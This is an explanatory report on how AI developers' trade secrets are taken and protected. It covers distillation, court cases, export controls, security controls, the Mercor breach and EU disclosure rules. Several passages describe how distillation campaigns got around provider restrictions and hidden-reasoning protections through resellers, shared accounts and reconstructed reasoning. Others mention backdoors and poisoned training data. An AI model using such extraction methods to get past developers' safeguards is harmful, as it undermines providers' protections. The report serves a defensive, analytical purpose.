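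ChinaTalk uses work by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, to estimate how much following the leaders helps. The top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which leaves a gap close to the seven months that Epoch observed.

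The agreement between the two numbers is weaker evidence than it seems. The institute had little direct evidence on distillation and relied partly on experiments that DeepSeek reported for its R1 model. Chinese companies might also have closed some of the gap by using their computing power more efficiently. ChinaTalk doubts this, because companies with more computing power can run more experiments and should find more improvements. That argument is reasonable but isn't based on a measurement. If it is wrong, distillation accounts for fewer months and independent discovery for more.

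How Chinese companies caught up with American developers matters for trade secrets. If they mainly found the methods themselves, the American developers' methods did not stay secret for long, and no law would have kept them secret longer. If they relied mainly on distillation, the methods may have stayed secret even though competitors gained the models' abilities.

### Distillation and the American advisory

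Distillation can bypass a secret design because the copying company needs only the other model's answers. Meta distilled its own Llama 2 models, and a competitor can do the same with a closed model by sending it many questions through the API. The resulting model learns to give similar answers, but it may have different layers, a different width and a different tokenizer. The competitor does not find out how the original developer mixed its data or rewarded its model.

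On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on a large scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the companies extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, starting in late 2024 at the latest, and probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and say it greatly reduced their costs and development times.

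According to the advisory, the companies got around regional restrictions through resellers known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. They collected examples of reasoning, software engineering, legal work and tool use, which the agencies call "proprietary functionalities and capabilities". Most of these are abilities that a customer can observe without learning the model's design. The lists also mention reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). This more plausibly means that the companies used the answers as training material than that the answers revealed how an American company trained its model.

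The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. This criticism is fair when the figure is compared with the full cost of building an American model. But published training costs usually also exclude failed experiments and salaries, so distillation would be only one reason for the difference.

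Some of the advisory's details about DeepSeek are inconsistent. It says the company used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But Anthropic released one of the 12, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025, and several others came out after DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek updated both of its models later that year, which may explain part of the mismatch. Sonnet 4.5 still cannot have been a source by mid-2025, so either that entry or the date range is wrong. This error is a reason to treat the advisory's detailed lists with caution, but it does not refute the main accusation.

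China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. A spokesperson called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral and common technique, Xinhua reported in *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The spokesperson added that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry also accused the United States of double standards and threatened countermeasures if it used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies. In AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), a Foreign Ministry spokesperson credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance".

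The two governments are partly arguing about different things. The American agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique but object to how the companies obtained access and how much they took, while the Commerce Ministry mostly defends the technique itself. Its point about double standards is stronger where American companies distil Chinese models. However, a developer that releases open weights under a permissive licence has given others permission to use them, which Anthropic and OpenAI have not done.

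It is also unclear whether trade secret law would help the American companies. A model's ordinary answers go to millions of customers, so any one answer would be hard to call secret. The companies might argue that a large, systematic collection of answers reveals something that no single answer does, and that false accounts are an improper means of getting it. Breach of the terms of use is a simpler claim, but a contract is hard to enforce against a customer who used a reseller in another country.

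A model's hidden reasoning is a better candidate for protection because providers now try to withhold it. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic and OpenAI conceal their models' full reasoning and use software to flag extraction attempts. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures reduced the data that distillers collected by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

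These measures are less effective for software engineering. When a model edits files or runs tests on a customer's machine, the customer can see each action even if the reasoning is hidden. A competitor can train its own model on those actions, then improve it further by testing whether the resulting code works. Researchers have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary, and other models improved markedly when trained on the reconstructions. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed about 16 million exchanges to Chinese companies, about 13 million of them to a MiniMax campaign that focused on coding agents.

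### What was at stake in the court cases

The best-known criminal case about AI trade secrets concerned the machines that train models, rather than the models themselves. Linwei Ding was a software engineer at Google who copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The engineer was also in talks to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and later founded another. According to *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, the information covered:

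- the design of Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, and the systems built around them
- Google's systems of graphics processors
- software that lets the chips communicate, and software that coordinates thousands of them
- a custom network card for fast communication inside Google's supercomputers

In the press release, "architecture" refers to chip architecture, and the release does not mention a model's layers, weights or data mixture. The information would have helped a company build a supercomputer for training models, and Linwei Ding told potential investors that this was the plan.

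In January 2026 a jury convicted the engineer on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but left the theft convictions in place. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), the espionage charges required proof that the engineer intended or knew the conduct would benefit the Chinese government, and the judge found too little evidence of that.

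The sentence on 1 September was one day short of 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months and that the judge thought it did not reflect how serious the theft was. American sentencing ranges for theft depend heavily on the financial loss, so such a low range suggests that prosecutors could not establish a large loss, which can happen even when they prove that information is valuable because it is secret.

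MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the sentenced engineer was appealing when the State Department imposed sanctions on the associated business network in October 2026. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that the sanctions covered five Chinese entities. Sanctions therefore allow the government to act against companies that an American criminal court may be unable to reach.

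In September 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued OpenAI in a federal court in California, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI employees to obtain trade secrets. These included Grok's source code and information about how xAI built and ran its data centres so quickly. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint but allowed xAI to amend it. She found that xAI had described what its former employees did, but had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged them to take secrets or that they used the secrets at OpenAI.

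The February ruling did not decide whether the source code or the data centre methods were trade secrets, but it shows how hard it can be to build a claim against the new employer when staff move to a competitor. Evidence that an engineer copied files may support a case against the engineer, but a claim against the company also needs evidence of what the company did. The company usually holds that evidence, and if the secret is a training method, its finished model may show no obvious trace of the method.

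### Export controls and unpublished training methods

Trade secret law leaves owners free to share their technology, but export controls can restrict a transfer even if the owner agrees to it. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department published the AI diffusion rule, which for the first time put certain model weights on its list of controlled technology. The new category covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It excluded weights that were already public, as well as all architectures and training methods.

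In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. The threshold would have become outdated anyway. If most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, a control with this threshold would have missed them, including some at the frontier. The threshold was based on computing power, although Kaplan attributes most of the progress in that period to algorithms.

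Unpublished training methods can fall under the export rules. The general regulations apply to technology, which includes information needed to develop or produce an item, but not to lawfully published information. An internal document that describes a training method may therefore be controlled even though a published paper with the same content would not be. Showing the document to a foreign colleague inside the United States can count as an export.

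Most unpublished information about training a general language model would fall into a residual category for items that the control list does not name. Companies can usually send such items abroad without a licence, unless the destination is embargoed, the use is prohibited or the recipient is restricted. Z.AI, one of the six companies in the 2026 advisory, became a restricted recipient in January 2025 under its earlier name, Zhipu. An American company would therefore have needed a licence to send Zhipu an unpublished data mixture, but could have sent the same file to many other foreign companies without one.

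The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in June 2025, would have the National Security Agency write a security playbook for advanced AI. The playbook would identify information that could help an adversary make progress, including core insights into how developers train and engineer advanced systems. The bill comes much closer than the diffusion rule did to naming training methods as an asset. The playbook would advise developers on protecting such insights, but it would not require a licence to share them.

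## Security controls proposed for data, models and suppliers

Trade secret law requires owners to take reasonable steps to protect their secrets but mostly leaves them to decide which ones, so developers turn to security standards. Sherman argues that ordinary security practices already cover many of the risks to AI data, and says developers can choose controls based on what is happening to the data, who might attack it, or which suppliers handle it.

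Suppose engineers at Alder, the imaginary company behind the pharmacy model, have designed a new attention block and described it in a ten-page document. They are also training a test version of the model, which produces logs of error rates, settings and crashes. Alder wants to keep both the document and the logs from competitors.

### Protection according to the state of the data

Security specialists distinguish between data at rest (in storage), in motion (being transmitted) and in processing. Sherman pairs each state with a control from NIST, the US standards agency. SC-28 covers data at rest and SC-8 covers data in motion, and both come from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. PR.DS-10, from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, covers data in processing.

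| State | Control | What it involves | Where it applies at Alder |
|---|---|---|---|
| At rest | SC-28, Protection of Information at Rest | Encryption, offline storage, and special hardware to hold the encryption keys | The document on a file server, and logs of finished training runs |
| In motion | SC-8, Transmission Confidentiality and Integrity | Encryption in transit, protection just before and after sending, and ways to disguise traffic patterns | The document in an email, and logs on their way from rented machines to Alder's office |
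| In processing | PR.DS-10, on data in use | Limits on accounts and access, monitoring for leaks, backups, and separation between programs | The document open on a screen, and software that turns logs into charts |

SC-28 works well against a thief who takes a disk, but much less well against someone who logs in as an engineer, because the server decrypts the document for any authorised account. Moving files offline would stop a remote intruder. Alder can easily do this with logs from finished runs, but less easily with the design document, which its engineers consult every day.

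SC-8 suits the logs because, even if Alder encrypts them, an observer on the network could notice that the entries had stopped and guess that the training run had crashed. Alder could hide the gap by sending dummy entries.

The controls are weakest for data in processing. Most files are processed by a program, and Alder can prevent other programs from reading the same memory. But engineers usually process a design document by reading it, and no control can erase what they remember.

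Sherman suggests that a company might give large weight files stronger protection than smaller, less sensitive datasets. Sensitivity is a better guide than size. For example, Alder's document is smaller than any of its datasets but could be worth more to a competitor than most of them.

None of these controls would detect a change made before Alder started protecting the file. Sherman makes this point about backdoors in architectures and about poisoned training data, which encryption would preserve along with the good data. For those risks, the brief recommends filtering the data and testing the network's behaviour and design.

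### Protection according to the attacker

Another way to choose controls is to start with a particular attacker. Sherman uses a US government framework that assesses risk from the threat, the vulnerability and the consequence, where a threat combines an attacker's intentions and capabilities. Two attackers with different capabilities could call for very different measures at Alder:

| | Engineer leaving for a competitor | Foreign military hacker |
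|---|---|---|
| Intent | To be useful to a new employer | To help companies at home catch up |
| Capability | Authorised access and the expertise to understand the document | Skill at breaking into networks, but perhaps little knowledge of Alder's projects |
| Vulnerability | Staff can download documents they no longer need | Contractors' accounts offer many ways in |
| Consequence | A competitor learns the design and why Alder chose it | Several competitors may get the document and the logs |
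| Useful measures | Narrower access, and alerts for unusual downloads | Separate networks, offline storage and close monitoring of contractors' accounts |

Trade secret cases often involve departing employees. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) describes a lawsuit between two training data suppliers. Scale AI alleged that a former executive downloaded more than 100 confidential documents, including strategies for a large customer, and shared them with Mercor. Encryption would not have prevented this if the executive was authorized to open the files.

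To guard against the hacker, Sherman suggests that a start-up could partition its systems and store false copies of its weights. Decoys would be harder to use for design documents. A convincing false design might waste months of a thief's time, but it could also mislead Alder's own engineers. Alder would have to tell them which version was real, and any of them could then tell someone else.

The framework also classifies consequences as fixable or fatal. Alder can restore its training logs from a backup if an intruder alters them, but it can't undo the damage if a competitor reads the design document. Alder therefore has good reason to spend more on keeping the document secret than its size or the number of copies would suggest.

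This approach depends on knowing who is likely to attack. In one of Sherman's examples, a university knows that a spying firm is good at breaking into routers but cannot decrypt large datasets. Few organisations know their enemies in this much detail. Some attackers also don't choose their victims in advance, such as the hackers behind the 2026 breach at Mercor, who planted malicious code in a software tool that thousands of companies used.

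### Know Your Supplier

The supplier checks borrow from those that banks make on their customers. Sherman's memo accompanying the brief separates checks on who a supplier is from checks on how well it protects its data. Alder would ask who owns its cloud host and annotation vendor, where they are incorporated and whether a foreign government could influence them. It would then ask about their security, such as whether all employees need more than a password to log in.

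Alder can put its requirements in a contract, train the supplier's staff to handle its files and request an independent audit. Sherman adds that companies can require suppliers to attest to their measures against data poisoning.

Alder should first consider whether a supplier needs to see an unpublished design. An annotation vendor does not, but the cloud host's machines have to run the model's code and will produce the logs. Alder would therefore do well to spend most of its effort checking the host.

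Sherman concedes that many suppliers reveal little about their own contractors and that public datasets often have unclear origins. The brief argues that ordinary software has the same problem, and that companies manage it with audits and continuous monitoring. Large customers can do this, but a small company like Alder could hardly insist on inspecting a major cloud provider and would probably have to accept a standard certificate.

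The brief recommends that organisations match each data component to existing controls and look for gaps, and that they apply "Know Your Supplier" to both ordinary and AI-specific risks. It also recommends that policymakers consider all seven components, and uses beyond chatbots, such as transport safety and drug discovery. These recommendations are sensible, but Sherman leaves human talent outside the scope of the brief. The brief therefore gives little guidance on protecting what Alder's engineers know, which the controls for Alder's design document don't cover.

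### Government guidance from 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 American agencies and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance on protecting AI data. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) lists ten practices, several of which suit Alder's document and logs:

- sort data by sensitivity, and set encryption and access rules for each class
- have whoever revises a dataset sign the new version, and record changes in a log that nobody can edit afterwards
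- process sensitive data in secure enclaves, which are isolated areas of a computer
- securely erase drives before reusing or discarding them

The agencies also say that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input. If an Alder engineer asks a chatbot to summarise the design document, the summary therefore needs as much protection as the original. Developers whose staff use AI for most of their coding could easily overlook this, and the assistant's conversation history may contain much of the design.

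NSA and its partners wrote the guidance mainly for organisations that use AI rather than build it. They examine three risks in depth: the data supply chain, poisoned data, and data drift, which is a gradual change in the data a system receives. All three concern whether data is accurate and free from tampering, so only the general practices will help a developer worried about a stolen design.

NIST is also adapting its control catalogue to AI. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes a planned series of overlays, each selecting controls for one kind of system and explaining how to apply them. NIST renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The document's examples of components to protect include weights and configuration settings, but not architecture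 or training methods.

One of the five planned overlays is for developers. According to *COSAiS Use Cases*, it will connect the general controls to NIST's published list of security-critical model files and records. In January, NIST (2026) outlined a different overlay, for predictive AI, and planned to release the first drafts by the end of June and finish the series in 2027. In October, that outline was still the newest document on the project's page.

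The examples in NIST's outline are software that predicts machine failures and software that screens job applicants, but the outline gives some idea of what developers can expect. Its controls include SC-28, Least Privilege, which gives each user or program only the access its task requires, and Prevent Exfiltration, which aims to stop data from leaving a system without permission.

### Why controls for weights transfer poorly

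Much of the work on securing models builds on RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sherman cites. RAND, an American research organisation, identified 38 ways to attack weights and defined five levels of security, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. It recommended keeping weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access and hardening the interfaces that programs use to access the weights.

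These measures work better because weights are very large and people rarely need to look at them. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it was limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights, and noted that the size of the weights gave defenders an advantage.

Suppose Alder limits a machine to sending out 1 gigabyte a day. An intruder would need almost two weeks to copy the 13.48 gigabytes of Llama 2 7B, and about five and a half years to copy a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each. A five-kilobyte page of design notes would take less than half a second. An insider could also photograph or memorise the page, which would produce no network traffic.

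Requiring a second person's approval is another common protection for weights. Sherman lists it alongside tight access controls and restrictions on the software that staff can run. The requirement is practical for weights because staff seldom have a reason to copy a whole model. But requiring approval every time an engineer opened Alder's design document would interrupt people many times a day, and they would soon approve requests without checking them.

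Training logs have some of the same weakness. The full log of a long run may be large enough for a traffic limit to slow a thief, but the most useful part could be one line showing the setting that stopped the run from crashing.

In June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* that protecting "algorithmic secrets" was arguably even more important at that point than protecting weights. There is a good case for this, because stolen weights become outdated as better models appear, whereas a stolen method could improve every model the thief trains afterwards. The playbook in the proposed Advanced AI Security Readiness Act reflects the same concern.

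### Compartments and delayed publication

A developer can limit how many people learn a secret, even if it can't stop them from remembering it. Intelligence agencies do this with compartments, giving people only the information they need for their work. In August 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company was doing the same with "compute multipliers", its term for improvements that make training more efficient. Many employees might know one of them, but very few would know them all.

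OpenAI has used a similar system called "tents". The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that employees working on the model that became o1 had to check that a colleague was in the project's tent before discussing it in shared parts of the office. One person told the newspaper that access was all or nothing at first, and that OpenAI later became more selective about what each person could see.

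Suppose an AI company has 120 researchers and 12 secret methods. If every researcher knows every method, any one of them can leak all 12. Dividing the researchers into 12 teams of ten, each with one method, limits a single leak to one method. But some of the 66 possible pairs of methods may work badly or especially well together, and no one on the teams knows enough to predict which. The company therefore needs a few people who know all the methods, and they become the most attractive targets for a competitor.

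Compartments can also slow research because teams may repeat each other's failed experiments, and fewer people can find a mistake in a design or notice that it makes a model less safe. The public evidence on these effects is mostly anecdotal, so it is hard to say how much the added secrecy slows a developer's progress.

Delayed publication protects a method after many people inside the company have learned it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. A six-month delay to one company's papers hurts a competitor much less than being six months behind on every method, because competitors also learn from other companies and their own experiments.

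The embargo hurts science, because outsiders can't test or improve a method until they read about it, and it hurts researchers, who build their reputations on publications. A former DeepMind researcher told the newspaper that being unable to publish was a career killer. If researchers leave because of the secrecy, the company may also lose the knowledge it was trying to protect.

### Confidential computing

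Compartments limit what Alder's own staff know, but the cloud host could still read the model's code and logs on its machines. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor keeps a program and its data encrypted in memory and decrypts them only inside the chip, so the host's software and administrators cannot read them.

Alder also needs to know that it is sending its files to a genuine protected machine, so it would keep the decryption key on its own server. When the rented machine starts, its processor produces an attestation, a signed statement that identifies the machine's hardware and software. Alder's server checks the signature and compares the software with the version it expects. If the signature is valid and the software matches, the server releases the key and the machine can load the architecture, weights and training data.

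This protects a design from the cloud host much better than a contract alone, but it still depends on the hardware being secure. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected servers. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which a cloud host has, so Alder would still need to check who owns the host and who can enter its data centres.

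Confidential computing also cannot hide a model's design from the engineers who work on it or from a data vendor that needs to know what the model should learn. Vendors are an especially difficult case because competing developers often use the same one.

### The 2026 breach at Mercor

Mercor, one of these vendors, recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data for AI developers. In April 2026 the company confirmed a security breach to Fortune. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that the breach began with LiteLLM, free software that connects applications to AI services. A hacking group called TeamPCP had added code to LiteLLM that collected login credentials. Another group, Lapsus$, later claimed to have Mercor's data.

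According to *Les secrets les mieux gardés de l’IA menacés après une fuite*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, the TeamPCP attackers reached LiteLLM by first compromising Trivy, a tool further up the supply chain that checks software for security problems. They used this access to steal a LiteLLM developer's publishing credentials, then released two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which were available for no more than 40 minutes.

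Reports of the breach often mix what Mercor confirmed with what the hackers claimed:

| Statement | Support |
|---|---|
| The attack on LiteLLM affected Mercor | Mercor confirmed it |
| Hackers took about four terabytes, including source code, user records and video interviews | Lapsus$ claimed it and published samples |
| The stolen data included customers' datasets or details of their AI projects | Unconfirmed reports |

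According to Nolan, the samples appeared to contain Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Such material could easily mention a customer's project, but it does not prove that a training method leaked. The summary of The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) says the attack exposed training methods, but the article itself says only that the hackers "may have" taken them. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* describes the contents as unknown.

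Meta paused all work with Mercor while it investigated, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*, which cites Wired. Clubic reports that OpenAI investigated but continued its projects, that Google was assessing the extent of the breach, and that Anthropic did not comment. The Next Web says Anthropic was also investigating.

Most of Mercor's largest customers stayed after the breach. By July the company was discussing an investment that would value it at $20 billion, twice its valuation the previous October. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers, under a headline that says Mercor lost Meta's business because of the breach. The others may have stayed because they found that little of their information had leaked, or because they had no good alternative.

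The hackers reportedly offered the data for $1 million, without promising exclusivity. Kannegieter calls this a good deal because Mercor pays its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. That comparison gives an idea of what the data cost to produce, but not of what the stolen files were worth, because a buyer could not know how much of the valuable material they contained.

Sherman's approaches would have helped Mercor and its customers to different degrees. Encrypting stored data would not stop an intruder with valid credentials. A list of likely attackers might not have included a group that compromised thousands of companies at once. "Know Your Supplier" is the most relevant approach, but Meta would have had to examine Mercor, then LiteLLM, then Trivy. Even then, an audit would almost certainly have missed the malicious versions because they were available so briefly. Waiting a few days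 before installing new versions of outside software would have been a simpler precaution.

Mercor already compartmentalized some project information. Clubic reports that its projects had code names, such as Chordus, a project to teach Meta's models to check their answers against several web pages. Contractors often did not know whose model they were training, according to Futurism. This limits what one contractor can give away, but it offers little protection if an intruder reaches the central systems that hold records for many projects. Contractors can also still see from the task itself what the customer wants its model to learn.

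CzechCrunch's *Pád nejmladších self-made miliardářů světa*, citing Forbes, reports former employees' allegations that North Korean operatives used stolen identities to pass Mercor's contractor checks. Some allegedly worked on projects for Anthropic and other American developers, where they could see what kinds of training data these companies were collecting.

A customer's methods can also spread through a vendor's ordinary business. In November 2026, ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* estimated that Mercor, Surge AI and other American vendors were selling roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data to Chinese developers. This data includes reinforcement learning environments. For example, a vendor might build a copy of PowerPoint in which a model practises making slides, and write rules for grading them.

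Mercor's chief executive has confirmed that the company has Chinese clients but says they bring in less than 1% of revenue, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. ChinaTalk cites a Forbes figure of 2% for the second quarter of 2026, though the two figures may cover different periods. The share could also grow. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win more Chinese customers.

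American developers can pay up to four or five times as much for exclusive rights to an environment, according to ChinaTalk. Exclusivity stops the vendor from selling the same environment, such as a PowerPoint clone, to a competitor. But the people who built it have learned which grading rules failed and which tasks were too easy, and they can avoid those mistakes when they build a similar one for someone else.

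## What developers are required or asked to disclose, and to whom

Developers can use contracts and access controls to decide who learns how they built a model, but disclosure laws require them to reveal some of that information. Neither the EU nor California had such a law for AI in March 2023, when OpenAI published its technical report on GPT-4. The company wrote that GPT-4 was a transformer, trained on a mix of public and licensed data and fine-tuned with human feedback. It withheld further details of the architecture, including the model's size, and did not disclose the hardware, computing power, training method or how it had assembled the dataset.

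The EU, California and New York have since passed disclosure laws for AI developers, and the G7's cybersecurity agencies have published a voluntary list. Even together, these measures would not make a developer publish everything OpenAI withheld, because most of the technical detail goes only to regulators or downstream providers.

Regulators use the information to check that a developer is following the law. Downstream providers need to know what a model can do and where it fails before they build a product on it. Public disclosure can help authors find out whether a developer trained on their work, but competitors can read it too, so a published detail is no longer a trade secret. In the table, "must" means a legal duty and "should" means a recommendation in a voluntary document.

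| Information | Regulators | Downstream providers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Must, on request (EU) | Must, in general terms (EU); should (G7) | No duty |
| Number of parameters | Must, on request (EU) | Must (EU), though the EU's form has only a range; should (G7) | No duty |
| Training method | Must, on request (EU) | Should (G7) | No duty |
| Data sources | Must, on request (EU) | Must, by type (EU); should (G7) | Must, in summary (EU and California) |
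| Computing power | Must, on request (EU) | No duty or recommendation | No duty |
| Lineage | Should (EU code of practice) | Should (EU code of practice and G7) | Must, in part (EU training summary) |

### The EU's documentation rules

The AI Act's main disclosure duties for model developers are in Article 53, which applies to general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform many different tasks. The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online copy of the text as amended up to July 2026, lists four duties. A developer must:

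- keep technical documentation, and give it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- give information to downstream providers that intend to build on the model
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training

Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum that developers must document for regulators, and Annex XII does the same for downstream providers. Both include the architecture and the number of parameters. The European Commission's *Annex XII* also requires developers to tell downstream providers the type and origin of the data and how they prepared it. Regulators can also get the training method, the computing power, the energy use, the amount of data and the reasons for the main design choices.

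The law firm Crowell & Moring says in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* that the obligations for the two audiences vary "slightly". But the training method and computing power are among the details a competitor would most want, and a downstream provider can also be a competitor.

The Act does not specify how detailed the description of an architecture must be. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, is more specific. Its Model Documentation Form marks which audience each entry is for. The recommended length for the architecture entry is 20 words, and the example given is "a transformer architecture". OpenAI's 2023 description of GPT-4 would have met that standard.

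Regulators also receive about 100 words on the main design specifications. A developer could complete both entries without giving the model's number of layers or width, so a closed model's configuration file may stay private even from the AI Office unless the office asks for more.

Several entries are less precise for some audiences than for others. Here is how they would look for Llama 2 7B, using the figures that Meta has published:

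| Entry | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 6.7 × 10⁹ | 5 to 15 billion | 5 to 15 billion |
| Training tokens | 2.0 × 10¹² | 2 × 10¹² | Not included |
| Computing power | 8.1 × 10²² operations | The power of ten only | Not included |
| Training time | Days elapsed, and about 8,000 days of A100 chip time | A range, such as one to three months | Not included |

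The figure for computing power is 6 × 6.74 billion × 2 trillion, based on a common rule of thumb of six operations per weight per training token.

The range of 5 to 15 billion parameters may not satisfy Annex XII, which requires "the architecture and number of parameters". The Commission notes that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A downstream provider could therefore argue that it has a right to the actual number, although the range is probably precise enough for most of its purposes.

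The form also discloses some kinds of model lineage more widely than others. A developer that modified or fine-tuned someone else's general-purpose model names that model to all three kinds of recipient. If the developer used distillation, it would mention the teacher model under the methods it used to generate synthetic data, and only regulators receive that entry. A company building on the 7B chat version of Llama 2 could therefore receive a properly completed form without learning that the 70B model had helped to train the 7B model.

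A company that becomes the legal provider of a model by modifying it needs to document only its own changes. Several companies may therefore each hold part of the full record of a heavily modified model.

The form has an entry for evidence of a model's authenticity, such as a hash of its files, but marks it for regulators and not for downstream providers. This is another odd omission, because downstream providers load the files and would benefit most from checking them. Developers can still publish the hash, and the Commission encourages signatories to consider publishing any of the documentation.

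Under the code, developers give downstream providers the part of the form meant for them without waiting for a request, and normally answer their requests for further necessary information within 14 days. Regulators must request information, and the AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of its request and limit it to what is strictly necessary. Developers keep each old version of the documentation for ten years after the model's release.

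Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X, the Musk company linked to xAI, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. A developer that refuses to sign still has the duties in Article 53 and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

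### The public summary of training content

The training summary is the only part of this information that Article 53 requires developers to publish. They must use an AI Office template that covers general information about the model, its data sources and how the data was processed. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, developers must post the summary on their website and everywhere else they distribute the model, no later than the model's release in the EU.

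For data collected from the web, the template calls for a list of the top 10% of domain names, ranked by how much content the developer took from them. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large developer that collected pages from two million domains would list 200,000 of them. A newspaper could probably find its own site on the list, but an illustrator with a small personal website might not, even if the developer had copied every picture on it.

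Competitors would learn which sites the developer used most, but not how it filtered the pages or how often it trained the model on each one. The template also lets developers report the amount of data in very wide bands. For text, the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so a developer that trained on 2 trillion tokens would reveal very little. Slaughter and May adds that developers can say less about licensed data. The data mixture, which is the stronger trade secret, therefore stays largely hidden.

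According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the last part of the template, on processing, requires developers to explain how they respected copyright holders' opt-outs from data mining and how they removed illegal content.

The public summary can reveal more about distillation than the form for downstream providers. In the summary, developers must state whether they trained on synthetic data, including through distillation, and name any general-purpose models on the market that produced it. A downstream provider interested in a model's lineage should therefore read the summary as well as the documentation it receives directly.

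### Open-source models and confidentiality

Article 53 of the EU AI Act exempts some open-source developers from documenting their models for regulators and downstream providers. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Every developer, exempt or not, must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training.

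The exemption is reasonable for architecture, since anyone can read the configuration file. It works less well for training details. A developer can publish a model's weights and architecture but keep its training method and computing power private, and the exemption means the developer does not have to document them for regulators either.

Llama 2 would probably not qualify. Meta's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines do not treat licences with such limits as free and open-source.

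Article 78 requires authorities to protect the trade secrets and other confidential business information they receive, request only the information they strictly need, secure it against intruders and delete it when they no longer need it. These rules also apply to the documentation that developers supply under Article 53.

Developers can be less certain that downstream providers are bound to confidentiality. The introduction to the code states that everyone who receives information from the form must keep it confidential, but Article 78 is mainly about public authorities and others who help to apply the Act. A cautious developer would also put a confidentiality clause in its contract with the customer. Article 53 preserves trade secret protection when developers inform downstream providers, but does not explain what happens if Annex XII requires a developer to disclose a secret.

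### What the EU enforces in December 2026

The duties in Article 53 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now request documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

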